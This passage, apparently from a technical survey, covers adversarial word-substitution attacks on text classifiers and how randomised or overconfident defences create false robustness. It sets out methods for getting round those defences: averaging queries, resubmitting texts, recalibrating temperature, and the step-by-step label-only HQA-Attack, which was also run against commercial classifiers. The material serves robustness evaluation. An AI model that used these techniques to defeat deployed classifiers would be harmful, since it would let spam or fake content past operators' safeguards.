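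Their theorem on averaging has a similar weakness. One term of the bound shrinks as the attacker averages more queries, but another does not, and Qin and colleagues infer that averaging can help only to a limited extent. With unlimited repeats, however, the attacker would see the exact average score over all possible noise. The ordinary guarantee for such attacks depends on the score's maximum steepness and curvature, and averaging over random noise cannot increase either. That guarantee would therefore apply to the averaged score, and the remaining term reflects a loose bound. Noise can still give lasting protection if fewer images fool the averaged classifier.

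In one set of experiments, the attacker had 10,000 queries per image, including repeats. Square Attack failed on 30.1% of CIFAR-10 images without averaging and on 12.1% when it averaged ten queries at each step. On ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, its failure rate fell from 35.3% to 17.1%. NES, an attack that estimates gradients, did slightly worse on ImageNet with averaging under the same limit, failing on 78.1% of images instead of 76.2%, because the repeats left fewer steps. When it was allowed ten times as many queries, its failure rate fell to 69.1%.

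Attackers can also change the size of their steps. In another set of tests, Qin and colleagues tuned both the step size and the number of repeats for each attack. NES then failed on only 5% of CIFAR-10 images, and its successful attacks averaged 843 queries, compared with 466 against the undefended model. On ImageNet, Square Attack failed on 10% of images and used 82 queries instead of 77. The noise was more effective against some other methods, such as ECO, which failed on 69% of CIFAR-10 images, but attackers can choose the method that works best. The noise reduced clean accuracy by 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 on ImageNet.

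Noise worked better when combined with adversarial training. Under Square Attack with tuned settings, it raised the attack's failure rate against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model from 49.9% to 73.0% and lowered clean accuracy by about two points. Adversarially trained networks tolerate noise better, so the defender can add more of it.

Tests published in 2026 show that the benefit of noise varies widely between attacks, even without averaging. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* gave each attacker 1,000 queries per image. On CIFAR-10, input noise reduced the success rate of a version of the Bandit attack from 82.7% to 11.6%, but reduced that of a version of Square Attack only from 99.4% to 80.5%. An attack that changes a small number of pixels succeeded on 79.8% of images without noise and 82.9% with it.

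A word-level attacker has less freedom to adjust the step size, because replacing a word is already a large change and the number of synonyms is limited. Replacing several words at once would change the score more for the same noise, but it would be harder to tell which replacement had helped.

### Submitting the same text again

Attackers can also exploit randomness by resubmitting a text that failed. If a classifier gives the right answer with probability p on each independent run, the probability of at least one error in N runs is 1 − p^N. A text that fools the classifier on 5% of runs has a 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, chance of fooling it at least once in 50 runs. The attacker doesn't need scores, only a way to tell whether an attempt succeeded.

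*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this weakness the "Nag Factor", a term from research on children who keep asking until their parents give in. The paper compares a randomised classifier with a version that fixes the random seed to use the same noise for every query. Both have the same average accuracy on a single try. The randomised classifier's accuracy falls after many tries, while the fixed version keeps giving the same answers.

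To measure the effect, they classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, grouped the results and took a majority vote within each group. The randomised version was less robust to repeated tries than the fixed one at every group size they tested, including groups of 100.

Taking a majority vote over more draws helps when single draws rarely misclassify a text or image. If 5% of draws misclassify an input, the majority of 100 draws will practically never be wrong. But if 45% do, the vote is wrong about 13% of the time, and an attacker who submits the input 50 times is almost certain to succeed at least once. AdvFooler uses one draw per query, so it is more exposed to retrying than a defence that combines many. Combining draws would reduce that risk but also give the attacker steadier scores.

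Lucas and colleagues also argue that randomness is usually unnecessary for robustness against attackers who have the model's weights. They attacked three randomised image defences and fixed-seed versions of each. A defence that votes over noisy copies was about equally robust in both versions once it used five copies, and the two versions of a defence that cleans images with an energy-based model gave nearly identical results.

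DiffPure, a diffusion purifier, is a less convincing example. It kept 88% accuracy with new noise each time and 67% with one fixed noise pattern, although alternating between two patterns raised this to 83%. Lucas and colleagues emphasise that the fixed version kept most of the robustness. The 21-point difference could come from real protection or from the noise disrupting the attack. Later, stronger tests put such purifiers at about 46%, which suggests that at least some of the 88% was false robustness.

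Fixing the seed should have a much larger effect on AdvFooler. If both queries use the same noise v, the measured importance is approximately I + (a − b)·v, with variance ν‖a − b‖². Deleting one word may change the gradient only a little. If so, a and b are nearly equal, most of the noise cancels, and the attacker gets almost the same guidance as from an undefended model. Running TextFooler against a fixed-seed AdvFooler would show how much robustness remains when the noise no longer misleads the attacker.

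AdvFooler may still be worthwhile, because it was designed for attackers who don't have the model's weights. Lucas and colleagues accept that randomness makes models more robust to query-based black-box attacks. They add that it makes those attacks less useful for evaluating a defence, and recommend that designers of randomised defences also test a deterministic version.

### When extra queries are a real cost

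Noise protects a classifier in practice if the operator can enforce a query limit that allows an ordinary attack but blocks one that repeats each query enough times to average out the noise. Against undefended BERT on AG's News, TextFooler uses 317 queries on average, and repeating each 25 times would take 7,925. If an account could submit 500 texts a day, the ordinary attack would finish in one day and the averaged one in 16. A limit of 100 queries would stop most of these attacks without any noise, while a limit of 100,000 would allow even the averaged attack.

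An accuracy figure for a defence like AdvFooler therefore needs a stated query limit. On AG's News, 50.1% is a fair estimate for attackers who are limited to 50 queries per word and average either every query or none. 41.0% is a better estimate for attackers who can make ten times as many queries. An attacker who repeated only the close comparisons might push accuracy below 50.1% within the original limit, just as averaging ten queries at each step made Square Attack more effective on images.

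The value of a successful attack matters as much as its cost. Suppose each query costs a tenth of a cent. The extra queries raise the cost of altering one text from about 32 cents to about $8, which may deter someone who wants to post a single fake review but would hardly matter to a spammer who can send the same altered message to a million people. Lucas and colleagues have attackers like the spammer in mind when they describe settings where queries are cheap and low-risk but success pays well.

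Repeated queries can also expose the attacker. TextFooler sends hundreds of nearly identical texts even without averaging, and averaging multiplies that number. Qin and colleagues describe detectors that compare each query with earlier ones, but note that attackers can space their queries far apart, which forces the defender to store and search a long history. Attackers could also divide the queries among many accounts.

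An operator could make simple repetition useless by deriving the noise from the text itself, so that the same text always gets the same score. Attackers might get round this by making each copy slightly different, for example with an extra space or full stop, unless the program removes such differences before choosing the noise. As early as 2018, *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* simulated an attacker who dealt with inconsistent answers by submitting each probe several times and discarding any whose answers varied. This raised the attack's effectiveness by 16.7%.

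Query limits, like majority votes, offer little protection against attackers who can run the base classifier themselves. Operators can add AdvFooler to a downloaded model without changing the weights, which increases this risk because an attacker may be able to download the same model. Attackers without the exact weights could still train a similar classifier and hope that texts that fool it also fool the target. Hoang and colleagues did not test AdvFooler against such attacks.

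## Overconfident classifiers: the same illusion without randomness

AdvFooler disrupts an attack by randomly changing the scores between queries. Raina and colleagues found in 2024 that a classifier with no randomness can disrupt an attack just as much if it is so confident that its scores hardly move when a word changes. A designer can produce this effect on purpose by changing one number, the temperature, and some training methods produce it by accident.

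### What the temperature changes

A network turns its logits into probabilities with the softmax function. The temperature T divides every logit first:

P(c) = exp(l_c / T) / [exp(l_1 / T) + … + exp(l_C / T)]

Here l_c is the logit of class c, and C is the number of classes. Classifiers normally use T = 1. A lower temperature increases the differences between the logits and moves the top class's probability towards 100%, while a higher one shrinks them and moves every class's probability towards 1/C. With logits of 2 and 0, the first class has a probability of 88% at T = 1, 99.995% at T = 0.2 and 55% at T = 10.

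Changing the temperature doesn't change the predicted label. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number leaves the largest one largest, and softmax always gives the largest logit the highest probability. (The only exception is when the computer rounds two nearly equal probabilities to the same value, creating a tie.) Any text that fools the model at one temperature therefore fools it at every other. Replacing the vote in SAFER or RSMI with averaged scores changed the classifier as well as the scores, but a new temperature changes only the scores, so any resulting rise in accuracy under attack is entirely false robustness.

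### Tests on film reviews

Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on Rotten Tomatoes, a two-class dataset of short reviews of films. They attacked it with four attacks from the open-source library TextAttack, using the default settings. They then changed the trained model's temperature to make it overconfident or underconfident, and repeated the attacks. The table shows accuracy, averaged over three training runs. "Recalibrated" means that the attacker first divided the logits by a new temperature to make confidence match accuracy again. DDi-AT is a form of adversarial training.

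| Classifier | No attack | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 89.0% | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.1% |
| Underconfident | 89.0% | 31.2% | 21.0% | 25.2% | 32.2% |
| Overconfident | 89.0% | 37.7% | 54.4% | 59.3% | 65.6% |
| Overconfident, recalibrated | 89.0% | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.5% | 21.6% |
| DDi-AT | 87.9% | 39.2% | 56.5% | 61.1% | 66.7% |
| DDi-AT, recalibrated | 87.9% | 31.8% | 18.4% | 23.1% | 22.9% |

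Making the classifier overconfident tripled its accuracy under TextFooler, and recalibration removed the entire gain. The best of four ordinary adversarial training methods reached 22.4% accuracy under the same attack. Without recalibrating, a researcher would have ranked a temperature change, which does not improve robustness, far above all four methods.

BAE lost much less of its power than the other attacks. The substitute words it proposes can reverse a sentence's meaning, so a single swap may flip the label often enough that the attack has little need for the scores.

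The effect appeared with other models and datasets too. Under TextFooler, overconfidence raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the film reviews from 17.0% to 53.6% and BERT's from 21.0% to 45.8%. DeBERTa's accuracy rose from 31.6% to 84.8% on AG's News, but only from 5.8% to 16.6% on a set of tweets sorted into six emotions.

### How rounding hides the scores

Raina and colleagues attribute the failed attacks to the narrow range of the confidence values, which they say gives the attacker a very noisy signal. With two classes, a narrow range can't be the whole explanation. The true class's probability then depends only on g, the gap between its logit and the other one:

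P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g / T))

At every temperature, a smaller gap gives the true class a lower probability. If deleting "superb" lowers that probability more than deleting "lovely" at T = 1, it also does so at T = 0.01. TextAttack's version of TextFooler ranks words by the score after each deletion, which the TextAttack code for the attack's goal defines as 1 − P(true). The attack depends only on which of two scores is higher, so in exact arithmetic it would make the same choices at every temperature and leave 17.8% accuracy each time.

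The recalibrated results support this. Recalibration lowered the overconfident model's average confidence to 90.4%, while the baseline's was 97.1%, so the two models were running at different temperatures. Yet their accuracy matched to two decimal places under both TextFooler (17.82%) and BAE (31.39%).

But computers round their results. TextAttack applies softmax in 32-bit arithmetic, where the next number above 1 is about 1.2 × 10^−7 higher. The sum 1 + exp(−g/T) therefore rounds to exactly 1 when exp(−g/T) falls below about 6 × 10^−8, or once g/T passes 16.6. For any larger g/T, the true class has a probability of exactly 1 and the attacker's score is exactly 0.

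For the film review from the first section, the table gives the score for "positive" after each deletion, calculated from the same logits at three temperatures.

| Word deleted | T = 1 | T = 0.1 | T = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.94 | 1 | 1 |
| superb | 0.71 | 0.99987 | 1 |
| lovely | 0.80 | 0.999999 | 1 |
| ending | 0.88 | 1 | 1 |
| acting | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| plot | 0.93 | 1 | 1 |
| drags | 0.98 | 1 | 1 |

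At T = 0.1, the attack can still find the two most important words, but the other four are tied. Replacing "superb" with "grand" lowers the score from 1 to 0.9997, so TextFooler keeps the swap and goes on to flip the label as before. At T = 0.04, every deletion gives the same score, and so does the swap to "grand", so TextFooler puts "superb" back. It now succeeds only if some single swap flips the label or comes very close to flipping it.

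The overconfident model in the tests was probably more extreme than this. Lowering the temperature shrinks the average shortfall from full confidence roughly in proportion, because only texts near the boundary still add to it. The shortfall fell from 2.92 to 0.02 percentage points, which suggests a temperature near 0.01. At that temperature, any text that the baseline scored above about 54% would score exactly 100%. TextFooler still fooled the overconfident model on about two in five of the texts that the model had classified correctly, compared with four in five for the baseline. Most of those successes may have come from single swaps that flip the label.

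Raina and colleagues also compared the order in which the attacks ranked the words of each review. For TextFooler, the average rank correlation between the baseline and the overconfident model was 0.29, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation would have been 1 in exact arithmetic, so this is strong evidence that rounding changed the order. The change resembles noise, even though the overconfident model gives the same scores every time. It happens because many words are tied and the program still has to put them in some order.

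PWWS has a second weakness. It multiplies the drop in the true class's probability from a word's best synonym by a weight based on the drop from hiding the word, and temperature affects these two quantities differently. Suppose the true class has a probability of 97% on the original text. Hiding word A lowers this to 55%, and A's best synonym lowers it to 70%. For word B, the figures are 95% and 64%. PWWS ranks A first at T = 1, but the same logits put B first at T = 0.2, even without rounding. B's best synonym now lowers the probability 3.7 times as much as A's does, compared with 1.2 times at T = 1, while A's weight is only 1.3 times B's. This weakness can't be the main problem, though, because the rank correlation for PWWS was 0.28, almost the same as for TextFooler, which has no such weighting.

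With more than two classes, temperature can change how edits rank by score even in exact arithmetic. Suppose one edit leaves the true class's logit 2 above one rival's and 10 above another's, while a second edit leaves it 2.5 above both. The second edit lowers the true class's probability more at T = 1, but the first lowers it more at T = 0.2. An attack may do reasonably well following either ranking, so rounding is probably still the larger problem on datasets like AG's News.

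A tester who has the logits could avoid the problem by making the attack follow the gap between the true class's logit and the highest other logit, which needs no temperature. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic would help less, because the probability would still become exactly 1, only at a gap of about 37 instead of about 17.

### How training causes overconfidence by accident

DDi-AT adapts a method that Latorre and colleagues published for image classifiers in 2023. For each training text, it creates several attacked versions by shifting the word vectors and combines their gradients into one direction that should reduce the loss on all of them. It then divides this combined gradient by its length, a step called gradient normalisation, so that every batch of training texts contributes a gradient of the same size.

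When Raina and colleagues removed the normalisation, the model's average confidence fell from 99.97% to 96.98%, while its clean accuracy stayed at about 88%. With gradient clipping, a common alternative that shortens only unusually long gradients, average confidence was 97.16%. They then added normalisation to ordinary training, which uses no attacked texts. Average confidence rose from 97.08% to 99.96%. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.8% to 47.2%, but fell to 18.8% after recalibration.

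These experiments show that normalisation causes the overconfidence, but not why. It probably does so by stopping the training signal from shrinking as the model grows more confident. With two classes, the slope of the loss with respect to the logit gap has size 1 − p, where p is the true class's probability. The slope is 0.4 for a text at 60% confidence and 0.0003 for one at 99.97%, so without normalisation, texts that the model has already learned have almost no further effect on training. Normalisation scales the effect of a batch of such texts up to full strength. Since the model already labels them correctly, the easiest way to reduce the loss further is to keep widening the logit gaps.

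Other kinds of adversarial training show the same problem when they use normalisation. For a version based on PGD, accuracy under TextFooler fell from 58.0% to 17.7% after recalibration. Without normalisation, it was 19.9% before and after recalibration. The paper reports a similar drop, from 54.3% to 15.1%, for ASCC, which trains on mixtures of synonyms' word vectors. But the recalibrated ASCC figures are identical to those for ASCC without normalisation under every attack, so they may not be a separate measurement.

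Overconfidence can also mislead someone tuning a defence. Raina and colleagues varied the number of PGD steps that DDi-AT used to create each attacked training text. As the number of steps rose from three to seven, accuracy under PWWS fell from 61.1% to 40.1% before recalibration but rose from 23.1% to 31.2% after it. A designer who never recalibrated would choose three steps, which gave the least robust of these models. RanMASK's designers gave a similar warning about choosing a masking rate by its voting results.

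### Two ways to recalibrate

The simpler remedy fits the temperature to ordinary texts.

1. Collect labelled texts that nobody has altered, and record the classifier's logits for each.
2. Find the temperature T_a that minimises the sum of −log P(c*) over these texts, where c* is a text's true class. This sum, the negative log-likelihood, penalises confident mistakes heavily, so its minimum lies where confidence roughly matches accuracy.
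3. Divide the logits by T_a and run the attack on the rescaled model.
4. Submit the altered texts to the original classifier and count how many it gets wrong.

The last step ensures that the result describes the classifier the company actually runs, since the rescaled model is used only to find the texts. Temperature scaling suits this purpose because it keeps the order of the logits, so a text that fools the rescaled model also fools the original. Raina and colleagues also tried a multi-class version of Platt scaling, a more flexible way to recalibrate. It was unstable, leaving the overconfident model with 34.6% accuracy under TextFooler and a standard deviation of 17.9 points across runs.

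The second remedy looks directly for the temperature at which an attack does best. The published code works as follows.

1. Attack the validation texts with DeepWordBug at T = 1 and at T = 10, and compare the accuracy that remains.
2. If accuracy is lower at T = 10, search between 1 and 1,000,000. Otherwise, search between 10^−10 and 1.
3. Narrow the range with Brent's method, which finds the lowest point of a curve from a small number of trials. Each trial is a complete attack on the validation texts.
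4. Use the best temperature for the real attack, and check the altered texts on the original classifier.

This works if accuracy has a single low point as the temperature changes, and Raina and colleagues found that it nearly does. But the code searches a very wide range on a linear scale and stops after ten iterations. In ten steps, golden-section search, the simpler method that Brent's extends, would narrow a range of a million only to about 8,000. A tester could cover small and large temperatures more evenly by trying powers of ten.

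Both remedies brought the overconfident model back to 17.8% under TextFooler and left DDi-AT at 18.4% and 18.9%. Raina and colleagues recommend the first as a minimum in every robustness test because it is much faster. It would also suit a real attacker better, who would need to send only ordinary texts to the classifier before the attack begins. The search requires sending many near-identical texts, which the operator might notice.

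### Why underconfident models need the search

Fitting the temperature to clean texts did not work for the underconfident model. Its accuracy rose from 21.0% to 21.9% under TextFooler and from 25.2% to 27.6% under PWWS. The search reduced these figures to 17.8% and 20.9%, close to the baseline.

Raina and colleagues suggest that the fit fails because the right temperature lies between 0 and 1, a narrow target for gradient descent. A more specific reason is probably that the loss is almost flat at the starting temperature. The underconfident model's average confidence was 50.00007%, which corresponds to a logit gap of about 0.000003. Even if the program summed the losses of all 1,070 or so validation texts, 5,000 steps at the learning rate of 0.01 would lower the temperature by less than 0.1, when it needs to fall to around a millionth. After the fit, average confidence was 50.00004%, slightly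 further from where it should have been.

Rounding can also explain why underconfidence hindered the attacks less than overconfidence did. Just above 0.5, 32-bit numbers are about 6 × 10^−8 apart. That leaves about 12 possible values between the average score and the point where the label flips, which is few but still useful to an attacker. Underconfidence had a larger effect on AG's News, where it raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 59.2%. Each edit to a news item may change the scores too little to survive rounding, because other words still reveal the topic.

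### The robustness that survived

Raina and colleagues also used temperature to make models more robust. They trained a model with its logits divided by 200, which brings the class probabilities close together during training. To reduce the loss, the network has to push its logits much further apart. The finished model runs at T = 1 and is extremely overconfident, so its accuracy under TextFooler was 56.6% before recalibration. Recalibration reduced this to 26.8%, which is still eight points above the 18.8% of a model trained in the same way at T = 1. Accuracy also rose by 3.4 to 14.1 points under the other three attacks, while clean accuracy fell by one point.

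More training does not explain the gain. Doubling the number of passes through the data at T = 1 left accuracy under TextFooler unchanged at 18.8%. Texts produced by attacking the ordinary model did not remove the gain either. The high-temperature model's accuracy on those texts was 46.9%, compared with 26.8% when it was attacked directly.

The results on other datasets are mixed. The table compares training at T = 1 with training at the higher temperature that gave the best accuracy under TextFooler. All results are after recalibration.

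| Dataset | T = 1 | Best higher T | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 18.8% | 26.8% (T = 200) | −1.0 points |
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 5.4% | 9.2% (T = 10) | +0.5 |
| QNLI | 20.7% | 23.5% (T = 50) | −0.2 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 38.8% | 43.9% (T = 10) | +0.8 |
| Twitter emotions | 6.5% | 11.8% (T = 200) | −7.1 |
| AG's News | 29.5% | 29.1% (T = 1.5) | about 0 |

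Picking the best temperature from these results makes the method look slightly better than it is. The gains on QNLI and MRPC are no larger than the variation between training runs. On AG's News, training at T = 20 lowered accuracy under TextFooler to 23.5%. But when Raina and colleagues trained on only 10,000 of the news items, the same temperature raised that accuracy from 32.3% to 38.3%. They don't know why the full dataset gave the opposite result.

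Raina and colleagues suggest that wider gaps between the logits make attacks harder because the attacker has a larger gap to close, but they leave a rigorous explanation to future work. Wider gaps can produce a real gain in robustness only if they grow more than the effect of a single word does. If training multiplied every logit by 200, each edit would also move the logits 200 times as far, and the attacker would need exactly the same edits.

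The 26.8% could still include some false robustness, because it was measured at the temperature fitted to clean texts, the same remedy that failed on the underconfident model. Searching for the most damaging temperature would be a stronger test, as would an attack that follows the logit gap.

### When the logits are out of reach

Both remedies assume that the attacker can read the logits. Attackers can sometimes use unrounded probabilities instead, because the logarithm of a class's probability equals its logit divided by the temperature, minus a number that is the same for every class. A 32-bit number can also get much closer to 0 than to 1, so the true class's probability becomes exactly 1 at a gap of about 17, but the other class's probability reaches exactly 0 only at a gap of around 90 to 100. In the film review at T = 0.04, an attacker could therefore still rank the words from the score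 for "negative". At T = 0.01, most of that information would be gone, and an operator could remove it at any temperature by rounding the probabilities to two decimal places.

An attacker with neither logits nor usable probabilities can reuse texts that fool another model. Raina and colleagues tested this by attacking the baseline and submitting the altered texts to DDi-AT. Its accuracy was 52.5% on the texts from TextFooler, 50.0% on those from PWWS and 48.5% on those from DeepWordBug. All three accuracies are lower than when DDi-AT was attacked directly without recalibration, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. But they are far above the 18 to 23% that remained after recalibration, so reused texts can reveal false robustness without showing how much of it there is.

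An operator might therefore lower the temperature on purpose. This doesn't reduce accuracy or add computing time, and it stops many unmodified attacks. But customers would see nearly 100% confidence on almost every text, including those the model gets wrong. An operator willing to give up useful scores could instead report only the label, which hides more from an attacker.

Recalibration also can't restore scores that a defence never reports. If all of SAFER's draws vote for the same class, the vote share remains 100% at any temperature. Rescaling shares of 99% and 98% moves them further apart or closer together but keeps their order, so the attacker learns nothing new. Nor does rescaling remove AdvFooler's noise, since it scales the noise along with the differences the attacker wants to see.

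All these experiments used relatively small models trained for a single classification task. Raina and colleagues chose them partly because much larger language models were not clearly better at the task. Mistral-7B, with about 64 times as many parameters as DeBERTa, classified 88.9% of the film reviews correctly after seeing five examples, compared with 89.0% for DeBERTa. The researchers did not test whether extreme confidence also gives large language models false robustness, and they list this as a question for further study.

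## Attacks that see only the predicted label

An operator who reports only the label hides the scores that TextFooler and PWWS follow, and a nearly unanimous majority vote hides them almost as well. A label-only attack can still succeed in both cases. It starts with a heavily altered text that already fools the classifier, then makes the text more like the original, using the label to check that each new version still fools the classifier.

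*TextDecepter* (2020) and, four months later, *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) describe two early attacks of this kind. *HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a later one designed to work with few queries.

### Working back from a wrong answer

HQA-Attack works as follows.

1. Replace nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with random synonyms until the label changes. Each word has up to 50 possible synonyms.
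2. Restore one original word, choosing the one that makes the text most similar to the original while the label stays wrong. Repeat until every remaining restoration would bring back the correct label.
3. For each word that is still changed, try five random synonyms. Of those that keep the label wrong, keep the one that makes the text most similar to the original. Liu and colleagues call this the transition word.
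4. Estimate which direction in the space of word vectors would increase the similarity further, and look for a synonym in that direction that also keeps the label wrong.
5. Starting again from the original text, insert the new substitutes one at a time until the label changes. Then return to step 2. When the queries run out, return the successful text most similar to the original.

The direction in step 4 is

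u = α₁(v₁ − v̄) + … + α₅(v₅ − v̄), with α_j = (s_j − s̄) / (|s₁ − s̄| + … + |s₅ − s̄|)

Here v̄ is the vector of the transition word, and s̄ is the text's similarity to the original when it contains that word. v_j and s_j are the same quantities for five of the transition word's synonyms. The direction moves towards synonyms that increase the similarity and away from those that reduce it. The attacker calculates the similarities with a separate model, so this estimate uses no queries.

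The film review from the first section shows why flattened scores don't stop this attack. One of the two classifiers there gave "positive" a score of 0.94 until the label changed, and TextFooler never found that "grand" and "finale" together would change it. Suppose the random start is "The storyline drags, but the acting is grand and the finale is delightful", which the classifier labels negative. Restoring "plot" and "lovely" leaves the label negative. Restoring either "superb" or "ending" would turn it positive, so the attacker keeps "grand" and "finale" and, after these four tests, has the text that TextFooler missed.

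Maheshwary and colleagues begin in much the same way but improve the text with a genetic algorithm. It keeps up to 30 altered texts, combines random pairs and favours those most similar to the original. On IMDB reviews with BERT, the random start changed 20.1% of the words. Restoring original words reduced this to 6.0%, and the genetic algorithm reduced it to 3.1%.

### Success rates and query budgets

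Maheshwary and colleagues compared their attack with TextFooler on undefended models. The table shows the results for BERT, with 1,000 texts from each dataset.

| Dataset | Accuracy under TextFooler | Words changed | Accuracy under label-only attack | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 11.5% | 16.7% | 7.4% | 10.7% |
| AG's News | 12.5% | 22.0% | 5.8% | 12.2% |
| IMDB | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1.1% | 3.1% |

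The label-only attack did better although it received less information. On a defended model, that would be a warning sign of gradient masking, but here the attacks followed different rules. TextFooler rejects synonyms that change the meaning too much, while the label-only attack tries to maximise similarity without requiring a minimum. The label-only attack also searches for longer. After its restoration step, an average IMDB review has about 13 changed words, and the published settings let the genetic algorithm revise each of those words 25 times, trying up to 50 synonyms each time, which could take about 16,000 queries for one review.

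Liu and colleagues limited each attack to 1,000 queries per text. The next table compares the genetic algorithm with HQA-Attack on BERT under that limit. The similarity scores come from the Universal Sentence Encoder.

| Dataset | Accuracy under either attack | Words changed, genetic | Words changed, HQA | Similarity, genetic | Similarity, HQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 1.0% | 14.5% | 11.1% | 62.5% | 74.2% |
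| AG's News | 2.8% | 17.8% | 11.0% | 60.5% | 73.8% |
| IMDB | 0.1% | 5.6% | 3.6% | 83.2% | 89.2% |

Both attacks leave the classifier with the same accuracy because they share the random start, and an attack counts as successful once the start changes the label. The remaining queries affect only how close the text gets to the original. A success rate of 97% on AG's News therefore means that random synonyms can almost always change the label if the attacker is allowed to replace enough words. With a convolutional network, the starting texts had 43.5% of their words replaced on average.

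This makes the results hard to compare with those of the 2021 benchmark, in which Li and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.84. HQA-Attack's texts meet that limit on average for IMDB, but average only 0.74 for AG's News. A fair comparison would count only the final texts that meet the benchmark's limits. Human judges gave the original class to only 87.4% of the HQA-Attack texts from MR and 88.6% of those from IMDB, so some of the successful attacks may have changed the text's meaning.

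The attack also works on commercial services. Liu and colleagues attacked Google's and Alibaba's text classifiers with a limit of 350 queries per review. The altered reviews differed from the originals in 7.1% of their words for Google and 6.2% for Alibaba.

Li and colleagues thought it might be unfair to compare voting defences with others because the literature had no effective attack on voting defences. Maheshwary and colleagues had posted a label-only attack eight months earlier, but Li and colleagues' benchmark used only score-based attacks, so its results don't show how well SAFER or RanMASK would resist a label-only one.

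Liu and colleagues attacked a version of BERT trained with Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE), which Li and colleagues class with SAFER and RanMASK as an ensemble method. On AG's News, HQA-Attack changed 9.8% of the words in the texts where it succeeded, compared with 11.0% for undefended BERT, so DNE did not force it to make larger changes in those texts. That average may make the attack look stronger than it is, however, because a good defence stops it on the harder texts and only the easier ones are counted. Liu and colleagues describe DNE as adversarial training, so it is also unclear whether the model they attacked combined random draws.

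### Random labels near the boundary

Randomness can also mislead a label-only attack. The attacker tries to restore as many original words as possible, which brings the text close to the point where the label changes. A randomised classifier is most likely to label the same text inconsistently near this point.

Suppose restoring a word would produce a text that the classifier mislabels on only 30% of queries. The attacker should reject that restoration but will accept it 30% of the time. With ten such restorations to test, the attacker has a 97% chance of accepting at least one. Step 2 of HQA-Attack stops only when every remaining restoration has failed, so noise tends to make it restore too many words. The attacker may then end up with a text that the classifier usually labels correctly.

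How often this happens depends on the number of draws used to choose each label. The table shows how likely a majority vote is to return the wrong label for a text with two possible classes, counting ties as correct.

| Share of draws that choose the wrong class | 1 draw | 25 draws | 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 2% | 0% |
| 40% | 40% | 15% | 2% |
| 45% | 45% | 31% | 13% |
| 55% | 55% | 69% | 82% |
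| 60% | 60% | 85% | 97% |
| 70% | 70% | 98% | 100% |

With 100 draws, the label is unreliable only for texts on which the draws are almost evenly split. When the draws are nearly unanimous, adding more to a majority vote gives a label-only attacker steadier answers, while a score-based attacker still learns little from the vote share. SAFER and RanMASK, which used 100 draws on AG's News in the benchmark, should therefore disturb a label-only attack much less than AdvFooler, which used one.

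Attackers can also repeat each query and take the majority label. Against a defence with one draw, 25 repeats would give the error rates in the middle column, but a budget of 1,000 queries would then allow only 40 decisions. A method that needs fewer queries is to stop restoring words a little early, which leaves a text that fools the classifier more reliably but differs more from the original.

A steady label doesn't guarantee that the attack will succeed, because the attack still needs a starting text that fools the vote. Random synonyms may rarely provide one if the defender trains the base classifier on texts with random synonym substitutions, as SAFER does. If a thorough search found no starting text within the permitted changes, that would be better evidence of real robustness than a failed TextFooler attack, because flattened scores could not explain the search's failure.

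### Replaying examples made for another model

In some tests of defences, the attack never queries the defended system. The testers attack an undefended model, save the altered texts and then submit them to the defence. This is much faster than running a new attack against every defence, but it can make almost any model look robust.

Testing a model on texts altered to fool a different model can make an undefended model look highly robust. Maheshwary and colleagues attacked BERT on IMDB and submitted the altered reviews to two other models, neither of which had a defence. An LSTM, which reads a text one word at a time, classified 86.9% of them correctly, and a convolutional network 85.0%. Direct attacks reduced the two models' accuracy to 0.2% and 0.0%, respectively.

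The size of the error depends on the task. On SNLI, where the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another, two other models had 53.0% and 38.5% accuracy on texts made to fool BERT. Raina and colleagues likewise found that replayed texts revealed only part of their overconfident models' false robustness.

Replayed texts are easy to defend against because the original model misclassifies most of them only narrowly, as RSMI did many of its own attacked texts. In *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, Wang, Xiong and He (2021) altered 1,000 AG's News texts with TextFooler and then hid words at random. With 40% of the words hidden, a convolutional network again classified about half of the altered texts correctly, and its accuracy on ordinary texts stayed above 90%. Almost any disturbance may therefore correct the label of a replayed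 text, but an attacker who could query the defence would look for a text that is still misclassified after the disturbance.

Replaying does suit an attacker who cannot query the target at all. *Q-FAKER* (2025) studies this case, in which the attacker doesn't even see the predicted label and has only one attempt. This attacker has good reason to push the text well past the substitute model's decision boundary, so testing with examples from an attack that stops at the first success may underestimate the danger.

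### Randomized Substitution and Vote

Three defences that vote over altered copies of a text show how much the choice of test matters. All three are designed to detect attacked texts, and two also correct the label.

Wang and colleagues' Randomized Substitution and Vote (RS&V) makes 25 copies of each text and replaces 60 to 80% of the words in each copy with random synonyms, ignoring the most common words. It then adds up the copies' logits, so despite its name it is a form of score averaging. If the resulting label differs from the one for the unaltered input, RS&V reports an attack and returns the label from the copies.

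Wang and colleagues tested RS&V first on texts that attacks had made for an undefended model, then against attacks that could query the classifier and detector together. For comparison, they also tested FGWS (frequency-guided word substitution), which replaces rare words with common synonyms and uses no randomness. The table shows accuracy on AG's News with a convolutional network.

| Attack | No defence | FGWS, replayed | FGWS, queried | RS&V, replayed | RS&V, queried |
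|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic, with scores | 43.6% | 76.2% | 48.3% | 84.1% | 83.3% |
| PWWS | 37.1% | 75.8% | 45.4% | 85.1% | 81.4% |
| Particle swarm | 36.4% | 76.2% | 42.7% | 86.8% | 84.8% |
| TextFooler | 24.8% | 77.5% | 50.7% | 86.0% | 85.0% |
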